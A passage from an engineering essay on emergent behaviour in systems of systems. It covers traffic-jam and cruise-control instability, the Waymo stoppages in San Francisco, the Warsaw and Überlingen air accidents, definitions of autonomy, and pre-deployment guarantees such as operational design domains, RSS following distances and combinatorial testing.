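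Each method had only one run. The results for the first two are inflated because the best period was chosen afterwards, while the third had only one period under control. The other drivers were also told to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the jam themselves. Still, the jam returned in the first two runs when the controlled car went back to ordinary driving, which is good evidence that the car had been suppressing it. A short written rule was enough to do this, and a person following it achieved about half the software's fuel saving.

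The effect also appears outside the test track. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one controlled car in one of four lanes smoothed traffic on a motorway near Nashville.

### When the controllers make it worse

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a set time gap behind the car ahead. Early simulations suggested that it would smooth traffic, and one predicted that equipping 20 per cent of cars could almost eliminate congestion. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) compares such simulations with tests of cars that people can buy.

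The tests often found that cruise control amplified disturbances instead. In one study covering more than 1,200 miles, all seven car models did so at every setting. In a line of eight cars, a disturbance of 6 miles an hour grew to 19 by the last car, which dropped below its cruise control's minimum speed. If the disturbance grew by the same proportion at each of the seven following cars, each added about 18 per cent.

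A simple model explains how cars that behave well separately can do this. Let *T* be the time gap the car tries to keep, and *τ* a measure of how slowly it adjusts its speed. Behind a leader driving at constant speed, a single car settles down for any positive values of *T* and *τ*. A long line of cars damps disturbances only if

*T* ≥ 2*τ*

With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a car with *τ* = 0.5 passes this test and a car with *τ* = 1 fails it. A maker who tested each car on its own behind a leader driving at a steady speed would approve both. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, makers favour slow, comfortable responses, which make the line of cars unstable.

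The review also covers a 100-vehicle test of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. The controller's developers wanted this result, so the test shows that learning systems can produce useful joint behaviour but gives little evidence of how often they produce joint behaviour nobody planned.

### Unpredictable or only unexpected

In *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, Axelsson (2022) objects to defining emergence as behaviour that surprises people or that nobody can predict, as many writers do, because surprise depends on what the observer already knows. A traffic jam that forms without an obstacle may surprise someone the first time, but anyone who has read about the ring-road experiments can expect one.

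Philosophers distinguish degrees of emergence by how hard it is to derive a system's behaviour from its parts. With *weak* emergence, deriving the behaviour requires at least a simulation. With *strong* emergence, nobody could derive it from the parts even in principle. Whether strong emergence exists is disputed, and the philosopher David Chalmers accepts consciousness as its only example. Axelsson prefers a continuous scale and notes that engineers have to treat weak emergence as strong if a simulation would take too long.

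In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues call behaviour emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts. This definition does not depend on the observer. A traffic jam is emergent however well we understand it, because the concept of a jam does not apply to one car on an empty road. They consider emergent behaviour in systems of machines explainable in principle. In practice, people may fail to explain or predict it because they do not know everything that belongs to the system, the exact timing of events, or all the ways the members affect each other.

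Their strongest example of unpredictability is *deadlock*, in which programs wait for each other forever. Suppose one type of booking program reserves the payment system and then the seat, while another type reserves them in the opposite order. Each type works without fault on its own, but if both run together, one may hold the payment system while the other holds the seat, and neither can finish. Two machines on the field could get stuck in the same way if the tractor in the lane is waiting for a robot to leave the end of a row, and the robot is waiting for the tractor to leave the lane.

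Kopetz and colleagues call deadlock unpredictable "even in theory", because when two programs make a request at exactly the same moment, the hardware may serve either one first. Individual deadlocks are unpredictable, but an engineer who compares the two programs can see beforehand that a deadlock is possible, and can prevent it by making both reserve shared resources in the same order.

Researchers can likewise use the density threshold for traffic jams to predict that 30 cars will probably jam, but not which driver will brake first. For cruise control, they could have predicted trouble from the condition on *T* and *τ* if they had known the values. The early simulations were too optimistic because they assumed controllers that differed from those on sale, whose details manufacturers do not publish.

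The evidence therefore suggests that at least the kind of behaviour that will occur can be predicted in principle, even if it is unexpected. But predicting it requires someone to know the rules of every member system. In the field, each maker knows only its own system's rules, and some of those are learned and cannot be read even by the maker.

### Do interactions grow exponentially?

The number of pairs of systems that can interact grows quadratically with the number of systems, although engineers sometimes say that interactions grow exponentially. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of possible groups of two or more does grow exponentially. It is 2^*n* − *n* − 1, which roughly doubles with each system added.

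| Systems | Pairs | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 22 | 231 | 4,194,281 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Some problems arise only when three or more systems interact. A robot, a valve and a tractor might cause no trouble in pairs but block a worker's way out of a row when all three are active. Most possible groups never form, because machines at opposite ends of a field rarely affect each other. If each of 100 machines interacts with six neighbours, only 300 of the 4,950 possible pairs interact.

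The number of possible combinations of conditions also grows exponentially with the number of robots. Three robots with eight possible conditions each have 512 combinations, while ten such robots have more than a billion. An engineer who has to check every combination faces this growth even if few pairs of robots interact.

The number of interactions is a poor predictor of trouble. When 22 drivers followed one another around a ring road, each responded mainly to the car ahead, which makes 22 links out of 231 possible pairs. Those links were enough to cause a jam because they formed a closed loop and each driver could amplify a disturbance.

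### What is particular to systems of systems

On a test track, the researchers choose the cars and keep them until the experiment ends, but the machines in a field can change within hours. A contractor's drone leaves at noon, and a neighbour's harvester may arrive at two. The machines that remain may also change, because each maker updates its software separately. If four makers each have three software versions in use, there are 81 possible combinations. If each maker releases one update a month, a field gets a new combination 48 times a year, and probably nobody has tested most of them.

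Separate updates cause more trouble when the systems learn. Suppose the tractor learned to forecast the robots' movements from last year's recordings, and an update now makes the robots wait longer at the end of each row. The tractor's forecasts become less accurate although nobody has changed its software. If its maker retrains it on new recordings, its behaviour no longer matches what the robots learned to predict. Products from four competing makers normally lack the advantage of learning together, which the simulated drivers had because they practised against each other.

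#### Each member has its own picture of the whole

Axelsson points out that a member of a large system usually observes only the few other members it deals with. In the field, the drone's map shows thistles in strip 4. The robots have marked strip 4 as too wet to enter. The irrigation system has recorded dry soil there every morning and watered it each time, and the tractor has recorded that the lane beside the strip is free.

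All four records may be correct, but none explains why the thistles are still there. The thistles take up water, so the soil dries out and the irrigation system waters it. The robots then stay away because the soil is wet, and the thistles keep growing. No machine is faulty or has sent another a wrong message.

Here the machines affect each other through the soil. Kopetz and colleagues call such a connection a *hidden channel* if the sender is unaware of it and the designers have left it out of their models. An engineer who checked every message on the field's network would not find it. Hidden channels are especially likely to matter when they close a feedback loop, as the wet soil does.

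This loop leaves strip 4 unweeded day after day, which is an example of *macro-level context*, meaning facts about the whole that no single member can observe. Somebody could discover this by combining the four records, but the records belong to different companies, and none is responsible for combining them. The farmer may eventually notice the thistles without learning why the robots avoid them.

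Even a little shared information can help a line of cars considerably. In one experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, a line of four cars amplified disturbances when each car relied on its own sensors, but damped them when the cars also communicated by radio. Another study found substantial gains even when each car received data only from the one directly ahead. Sharing information still depends on cooperation between owners and makers. One method, for example, works only if the clocks in all the cars' radio units agree.

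### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo was operating about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

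Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to ask Waymo to take its cars off the road immediately. Waymo suspended its service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. Tow truck operators spent hours removing cars. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published on 23 December, gives the company's account of what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where all traffic stops and takes turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes the software sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent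 requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited longer for an answer and added to the congestion.

#### How a backlog grows

The company has not said how many requests arrived or how many people answered them, so these figures are invented. If 25 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 10, the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front.

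If arrivals fall to 5 a minute after the rush, the staff reduce the queue by 5 requests a minute and need another hour to clear it. The queue also grows faster if waiting cars get in the way of others. If every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, about 500 requests are waiting after 20 minutes instead of 300, and a new request takes about 50 minutes.

| Change to the original example | Waiting after 20 minutes | Delay for a new request |
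|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 100 | 10 minutes at the old rate, 5 at the new one |
| Cars ask 60 per cent less often | 0 | No lasting backlog |

Requesting confirmation is sensible for a single car, which loses perhaps a few seconds. Problems arise when many cars request it at the same time for the same reason. A test with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this, just as testing one car behind a lead car travelling at a steady speed does not reveal that a line of cars is unstable.

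#### The critics

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Her criticism seems fair, since Waymo had written a response to dark traffic signals but had evidently not prepared for so many at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, thought the blackout showed what could happen in an earthquake and recommended disaster drills with city officials.

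Other experts suspected that the power cut had interrupted the mobile phone network and disconnected the cars from their assistants. Waymo does not mention this in its account. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor connection would also delay answers. There is not enough published information to work out how much each contributed.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* about three possible causes: lost communications, cars that rejected whatever the assistants proposed, and poor handling of requests when staff received more than they could answer. Waymo's description of a backlog fits the third.

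Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking other Waymo taxis. Suppose car A blocks car B, and B blocks car C. Answering C's request does not help until A and B have moved, so staff who answer requests in order of arrival may waste time on cars that cannot move. To choose the right order, staff need to know how the whole jam fits together. Smith points out that this is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

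#### Context that no car had

A car at a dark junction can detect that the signal is off, but not whether one signal has failed or a third of the city has lost power. Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars this macro-level context by sending them information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, this remedy corresponds to reducing the number of requests, which works better than doubling the staff.

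Waymo could do this quickly because it runs all the cars. Under Maier's tests, its fleet is not a system of systems, but the city's traffic as a whole is. The electricity company knew where the power was off, the police knew which junctions they were directing, and Waymo knew where its cars were waiting. Mayor Lurie's phone call to Waymo's chief executive brought this information together that Saturday, but such calls are a slow way to share context. Lurie asked for a direct line to Waymo during such events.

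### Stranded cars on 4 July 2026

The next large stoppage was not caused by a power cut, so the update about power cuts could not help. As crowds left San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, Waymo cars stood in long lines and in the middle of junctions. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that their batteries had apparently run out in the traffic jam. Witnesses saw cars stand still for up to 20 minutes, and Waymo's staff and the authorities took several hours to clear them. Two other cars caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was hurt.

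A car that has stood still for 20 minutes may have run out of battery, but it may also be waiting for traffic or for an assistant. If the batteries did run out, the cause resembles that of the December backlog. An electric car in a jam still needs power for its computers and sensors, so a reserve that is ample for a ten-minute drive to a charger may not last through several hours of standing traffic. All the cars in the jam use up their reserves over the same period, and each one that stops in the road lengthens the jam for the others. Testing one car's battery in normal traffic would not reveal this problem.

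Lurie then asked California for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Proposed federal standards are meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). Even after both stoppages, California gave Waymo final approval in August for a larger service area, which takes in the whole Bay Area and more of the state (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026).

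Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service indefinitely from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Its cars had held up traffic during floods the previous week, and more storms were on the way. A weather forecast is macro-level context that people can use before any car detects water. Taking every car off the road prevents the cars from blocking each other, but it leaves passengers without the service.

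## How this differs from conventional automation

A railway interlocking is a typical piece of conventional automation. It prevents a signaller at a junction from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. A signal can turn green only if the points ahead are in the right position and every section of track on the route is clear. Engineers list these conditions for each route in a table, and the interlocking applies them.

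| | Railway interlocking | Vegetable field |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the unforeseen case? | The signaller and the train drivers | The machines, unless the farmer notices and steps in |
| Have designers listed the situations? | Yes, for each junction | No |
| Can an engineer read the rule? | Yes | Only the parts that somebody wrote |
| Is the membership fixed? | Yes, until engineers rebuild the junction | No |
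| Has somebody specified correct behaviour? | Yes | For each machine, but not for the field |

The engineers can finish their list because the interlocking has so few inputs. Each section of track is clear or occupied, and each set of points lies one way or the other, so ten inputs have 1,024 combinations. A new train doesn't add a new situation, because the equipment registers only that a section is occupied. A cow on the line changes none of the inputs, but the designers could leave cows off the list because they expected a driver to see the animal and brake.

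Factories divide the work in a similar way. Programmable controllers run the machines, and Sifakis notes that trained staff supervise and coordinate them. An aircraft autopilot holds the altitude, heading and speed the pilots set, and the pilots decide what to do about a thunderstorm.

Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, finds the same reliance on people in a safety target for large aircraft. European guidance started from about one fatal accident in a million flying hours, with system failures causing about a tenth of them. It assumed that a new aircraft type has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a crash. Each failure may then occur at most

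(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

times per flying hour. The calculation leaves out the other nine tenths of accidents, which come from human error, severe weather and other causes. Harper points out that this makes sense only if the pilots handle every interaction between the aircraft and its surroundings. The driverless tractor has no pilot, so its makers also have to deal with the weather and the people in the lane.

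### Warsaw, 1993

Conventional automation can still surprise its designers. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The logic that controlled two of the aircraft's three braking systems had worked as specified.

Spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the logic released them only when its sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

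- *Spoilers*: either the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or the wheels on both sides are turning at more than 72 knots.
- *Reversers*: the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed.

Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. This was the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed, and 5 knots more than Airbus's allowed. A storm front was crossing the airport, and the control tower's wind data were out of date. The pilots landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They expected a crosswind and banked slightly to the right against it, so the right wheels touched down first.

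| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800-metre runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | The right shock absorber compresses |
| 4 | 1,113 m | The pilots have selected full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 m | The left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | The reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

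At that speed, the wings still carried much of the aircraft's 59-tonne weight. The alternative condition for the spoilers was not met either, presumably because the left wheels were not yet firmly on the runway and the right ones were sliding on water. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left shock absorber compressed.

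A rough calculation suggests that the nine-second delay was decisive. Once its braking systems worked, the aircraft slowed by about 2 metres per second every second. At that rate it would have needed about 1,900 metres to stop from its first contact with the runway, and it had 2,030. That margin is small for a wet runway, so the aircraft might not have stopped in time even if it had braked at once.

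The pilots could not override the logic, which removed the protection that conventional automation normally relies on, a person who can deal with a case the designers missed. The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, including not abandoning the landing, and named the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. It recommended that Airbus study how to let pilots use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even if the conditions were not met.

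Harper argues that the design had no flaw and that the weather exceeded what the system could cope with. On this view, the system was right to wait until the weight rested evenly on the wheels, because uneven braking can throw an aircraft off the side of a runway. This argument justifies a delay in the wheel brakes better than a delay in the spoilers, which would have helped to press both sets of wheels onto the runway. Harper makes a stronger general point that mathematical methods can prove that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification suits the real world.

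An engineer could have predicted the logic's behaviour by hand. If only one shock absorber is compressed and the wheels are not turning fast enough on both sides, the written conditions keep the spoilers retracted. Apparently nobody had asked what would happen if an aircraft landed like this on a short stretch of wet runway. Engineers can ask in advance what the detector will do with the kneeling worker in the vegetable field and still not get an answer, because they cannot read the detector's rule.

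### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft. Shortly before, the Tupolev's crew had received opposite instructions from an air traffic controller and from TCAS, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system.

TCAS detects other aircraft by radio and, if a collision threatens, plays a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The controller on the ground did not receive these instructions.

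*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. As his message ended, almost eight seconds later, TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing.

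The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had heard no reply, repeated the order to descend, and the crew confirmed it. The Boeing's crew also descended, following TCAS, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

The controller was working alone at two workstations. Technicians were changing the radar system, and its visual conflict warning was off. The warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for the controller to separate the aircraft before TCAS reacted. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the report because it overlapped with a call from another aircraft.

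According to the BFU, the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed TCAS instead, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended, which would probably also have prevented the collision.

Investigators also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. They came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines. The crew had to choose between two instructions with no clear rule about which took priority. The field has a similar gap, since no maker has specified what a robot should do when a valve opens beside a kneeling worker.

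Controllers had given instructions that contradicted TCAS before the aircraft collided. One such case is the first example in *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was still preparing at the time. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, ICAO now agrees that crews should follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller.

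None of this involved machine learning. Researchers had written a formal specification of TCAS, which Harper discusses as an example of good method. An engineer could use it to work out which instruction TCAS would issue, but not to predict which of two instructions a crew would obey. The surprise came from the interaction between TCAS, whose logic engineers could read, and people in several organisations.

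### Function, technique or degree

Since readable automation can surprise people too, some researchers define autonomy without reference to surprise. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, define it as an agent's ability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes around it. They divide this ability into five functions. Perception and reflection produce a model of the situation, goal management and planning choose the actions, and knowledge management updates the agent's knowledge, for example by adding a new type of obstacle.

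A lift needs none of these functions, because its inputs arrive as plain digital data and a fixed policy can meet its simple goals. The same is true of the A320's spoiler logic, so its failure at Warsaw does not make it autonomous.

In his earlier paper, Sifakis associates autonomy with "functionality and not with specific techniques". A chess-playing robot counts as autonomous even if it plans its moves using a search that its programmers wrote line by line and engineers can retrace every choice it makes. In Sifakis's view, machine learning is essential but meets only a small part of what an autonomous system needs.

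The two papers set different thresholds for autonomy. In the earlier one, an agent is autonomous if it uses at least one of the five functions. A conveyor that sorts potatoes with a neural network would qualify because it has perception, although it does the same job all day. Sifakis and Harel describe autonomy as the result of all five functions working together, which excludes the conveyor and fits ordinary usage better. Their definition might also exclude a weeding robot whose knowledge never changes after it leaves the factory.

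Practitioners disagree about whether a system that follows written rules can be called autonomous. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 45 papers, held a discussion with eight people and then interviewed five practitioners from the car, mobility and manufacturing industries. Some interviewees thought an autonomous system must develop its behaviour further without anyone programming the change. Others thought a rule-based system could be autonomous in a more limited way.

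In a joint interview, two software architects accepted rule-based systems as autonomous "as long as they offer the intelligence and autonomy in handling the tasks". This criterion is circular because it defines a system as autonomous if it offers autonomy. With only five interviewees, the study shows that opinions differ but not how common each one is.

The interviewees were arguing about how the car produces its behaviour, but Song and colleagues conclude that the dispute is about levels of autonomy. They refer to the scale for cars from SAE, an engineering association, which runs from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car needs no driver anywhere. This scale measures how the car and the driver share the work. A car that ran entirely on written rules could therefore reach level 4, driving itself within a limited area, if the rules were good enough, while a car with a learned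 steering policy is at level 2 if the driver has to supervise it.

Degrees of autonomy are more useful if engineers apply them to each function separately, as Sifakis does. The tractor might handle perception and planning by itself while the farmer still chooses its goals. Engineers would increase its autonomy by replacing the farmer's part in one function at a time. Sifakis and Harel nevertheless warn that small improvements to existing automation will not produce full autonomy.

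### Which difference the black box marks

In the DynaSoS project report, Adler and colleagues contrast autonomy with "conventional automation", use the term "black-box", and write that the designers themselves are often unable to explain beforehand what an autonomous system will do. The corresponding passage of the researchers' 2024 article, *Defining and Researching “Dynamic Systems of Systems”*, omits the contrast, the term and any mention of designers. It describes an autonomous system as relying on "learning or other techniques that make the behavior hard to predict".

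A system's behaviour can be easier to predict than to explain, or the reverse. The weed detector's labels are easy to predict but hard to explain in advance. At Überlingen, investigators could explain afterwards how each instruction came about, but nobody could have predicted the crew's choice with confidence.

The 2024 wording is easier to defend, because "hard" allows for degrees and "other techniques" covers planners that search. But it is less useful for distinguishing AI-based autonomy, since air traffic, chess programs and the weather are all hard to predict. The report's wording better captures what is new about learned components, provided that "explain" means deriving the behaviour from a readable rule and a description of the situation. The A320's logic can be explained in this sense, unlike the tractor's detector.

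The report uses the property to compare autonomous machines with conventional automation, and dynamic systems of systems with ordinary ones. Adler and colleagues call AI-based autonomy "one aspect" of the second difference. Sifakis and Harel also combine the two comparisons when they describe a shift from small, centralised, automated systems to large, distributed, autonomous ones. But they then separate the engineering problem of designing an agent for unpredictable surroundings from that of validating a system whose number of agents keeps changing.

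The black-box property is an important practical difference from conventional automation. A machine that works among people has to recognise them, and Sifakis and Harel call neural networks the best technology currently available for perception. Almost any autonomous tractor will therefore contain a rule that nobody can read. This is a result of current technology, not part of what autonomy means. If engineers could recognise people with readable rules, the tractor would be just as autonomous and much easier to explain.

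Being a black box does not reliably distinguish dynamic systems of systems from ordinary ones, because a system can be dynamic without being a black box. DynaZone, one of the project's examples, uses sensors to monitor loading zones in a city and reserves a zone for each delivery van on its route. If a van is late or an emergency vehicle needs the space, the system reassigns the zone. It adapts to the current situation, but a short list of written priorities could govern every reassignment.

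Ordinary systems of systems have always had members whose behaviour nobody could explain in advance, because many of those members are people. *Defining and Researching “Dynamic Systems of Systems”* describes both humans and autonomous robots as complex members whose behaviour in a particular situation is hard to predict and explain. The air traffic over Überlingen, which included a controller and two crews, was a system of systems by Maier's tests because the airlines and the Swiss air navigation company each ran their own operations. A road full of human drivers also has members whose behaviour is hard to explain in advance.

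The dynamic kind therefore differs mainly in that machines adjust the whole system as the situation changes, often faster than people could follow. Learned components make this possible in many more places, including fields and city streets, but they follow rules that people cannot read. They also replace human members who could be asked what they were about to do. The Tupolev's copilot could question the captain's decision aloud, although this did not help, whereas a weeding robot from another maker may send the tractor only its position and speed.

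## What can be guaranteed before deployment

The tractor's maker cannot predict what speed the learned policy will choose beside the broken pipe tomorrow morning, but can guarantee that the tractor will not exceed its written limit of 3 metres a second. Most guarantees that engineers can give before deployment similarly limit all of a system's actions without predicting any particular one, and each depends on assumptions that somebody has to check.

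### Limiting where the system works

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which designers intend a system to work. The tractor's domain might be one particular field, in daylight, on dry soil, with slopes below 10 per cent. Every claim about the tractor then applies only when it is inside that domain.

Restricting a system to a narrow domain greatly reduces the number of possible situations. With 20 contextual elements of five values each, the simulator needed about three years. If the domain allows only two values of each element, about a million situations (2^20) remain, and the same simulator finishes in about a second. However, each value still covers a wide range of real scenes, and a learned detector may treat two scenes with the same value differently.

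*Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from the German research and industry cluster SafeTRANS, describes the domain as a set of assumptions on which the system acts. Its examples include a driving function for motorway stretches without roadworks and one for roundabouts in countries where drivers mostly keep to their lanes. The vehicle would have to switch off the roundabout function in a city like Rome. A domain can therefore include assumptions about how other people behave, which are harder to check from a moving vehicle than daylight or slope.

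The machine also has to detect in time that it is about to leave its domain. The motorway function has to detect roadworks early enough to hand over to the driver. Waymo's cars failed at a similar task in the closed freeway lanes, and the company narrowed their domain by stopping freeway trips.

On the vegetable field, each maker states a domain for its own machine, and the group is covered only where all four domains overlap. If each machine is inside its domain 90 per cent of the time and the conditions vary independently, all four are inside together only 66 per cent of the time. One machine can also push another out of its domain. For example, the robots' domain may require dry soil, but the irrigation system wets the soil every morning while staying within its own domain.

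### Safety envelopes

A *safety envelope* is a limit on a machine's actions that rules out a particular harm, whatever action the learned policy selects. A speed limit is a simple example, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, is a more ambitious one.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which aims to guarantee that a self-driving car never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from driving into it. The model expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful where you cannot see far".

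*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes an approach that focuses more on breaking safety down into conditions engineers can check than on how to drive. Collision avoidance then follows from those conditions as a theorem.

#### The safe following distance

Suppose the tractor follows the borrowed harvester along a lane. In the worst case, the harvester brakes hard while the tractor is still accelerating, and the tractor brakes only after its response time. The smallest safe gap is

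*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v* and *u*: the speeds of the tractor and the harvester
- *ρ*: the tractor's response time
- *a*: the tractor's highest acceleration during that time
- *b*: the braking that the tractor can always achieve
- *B*: the hardest braking expected of the harvester

The first two terms give the distance the tractor covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the harvester covers while stopping.

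Let both vehicles drive at 3 metres a second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *B* = 4 metres per second squared. The gap is then

1.5 + 0.125 + 3.0625 − 1.125 ≈ 3.6 metres

The result changes considerably if an assumption is wrong:

| What actually happens | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 3.6 m |
| The harvester brakes twice as hard | 4.1 m |
| The harvester stops dead | 4.7 m |
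| The tractor takes 1 second to respond | 6.4 m |
| Wet soil halves the tractor's braking | 6.6 m |

In this example, mistakes about the tractor matter more than mistakes about the harvester. A tractor that keeps 3.6 metres away on wet soil follows the rule as programmed but can still hit the harvester.

#### Why the proof works

If the tractor brakes as the rule requires, the gap is smallest either at the beginning or when both vehicles have stopped. The formula keeps it positive in both cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey. Before any collision there must be a moment when the gap first becomes too small, and from that moment the required braking keeps the vehicles apart until the gap is safe again or the rear vehicle has stopped. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. It does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so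 it holds even for a policy that nobody can interpret.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS model. It treats vehicles driving in the same direction and vehicles driving towards each other as separate cases, and assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear to switch between them.

The proof also extends to several neighbours. The tractor calculates the highest acceleration that each neighbour allows and stays within the lowest of these limits. The limits cannot conflict, because the rule never requires a vehicle to speed up. If all vehicles respond properly and the assumptions hold, none will collide. This is unusually useful for a system of systems, because a property of each member extends to the group, so nobody has to test every combination.

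The makers still have to agree on values such as *B*. The tractor cannot measure how hard the harvester can brake, so it has to assume a value. A very high value makes it treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle, while a low one risks a collision if the harvester brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what drivers and machines may expect of each other.

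An RSS guarantee also doesn't ensure that the machines get their work done. Machines that never move satisfy the rule on following distance, and the Waymo cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco may have kept safe distances throughout.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) write in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that methods that restrict an AI system, or replace it with a traditional one when it crosses a safety threshold, can be applied widely but limit what the AI can do. Limiting a tractor to walking pace, for example, makes its safety easier to defend but its work slower.

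Perception is a more serious weakness. The formula takes the distance and both speeds as given. If the detector misses a kneeling worker, the tractor has no gap to calculate and never applies the rule. The theorem covers planning, so evidence about sensing has to come from tests.

### Testing combinations

Nobody can test every situation, but a much smaller set of tests can cover every pair of values. Any two elements with five values each have 25 combinations, and each test covers only one of them, so engineers need at least 25 tests. Twenty-five tests can be enough for up to six such elements, but not for more. For 20 elements, a few dozen tests are enough, while covering every combination would take 9.5 × 10^13.

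A set of this kind finds any failure that always occurs when two particular values coincide. It can miss a failure that requires three values to coincide, such as an overshoot that happens only on wet soil, downhill and with a full tank.

Fifty tests chosen at random have about a 33 per cent chance of including a particular combination of three values, and about an 8 per cent chance of including a particular combination of four. Guaranteeing that every combination of three occurs takes at least 125 tests, and every combination of four at least 625. That many tests are manageable in a simulator, but less so in field trials.

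Combinatorial testing assumes that the result of one test holds for every scene with the same parameter values. This assumption is reasonable for a written rule with known thresholds, but much weaker for a learned policy, which may react strongly to a small change in the scene that leaves those values the same.

A system can also *overfit* to a fixed list of tests, learning to pass them without improving elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this objection to testing self-driving cars on catalogues of scenarios. Keeping some tests secret would help, but it would not show that the catalogue is complete.

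### Counting failures

Engineers can also let the machine work under realistic conditions and count its failures. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* per trial. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

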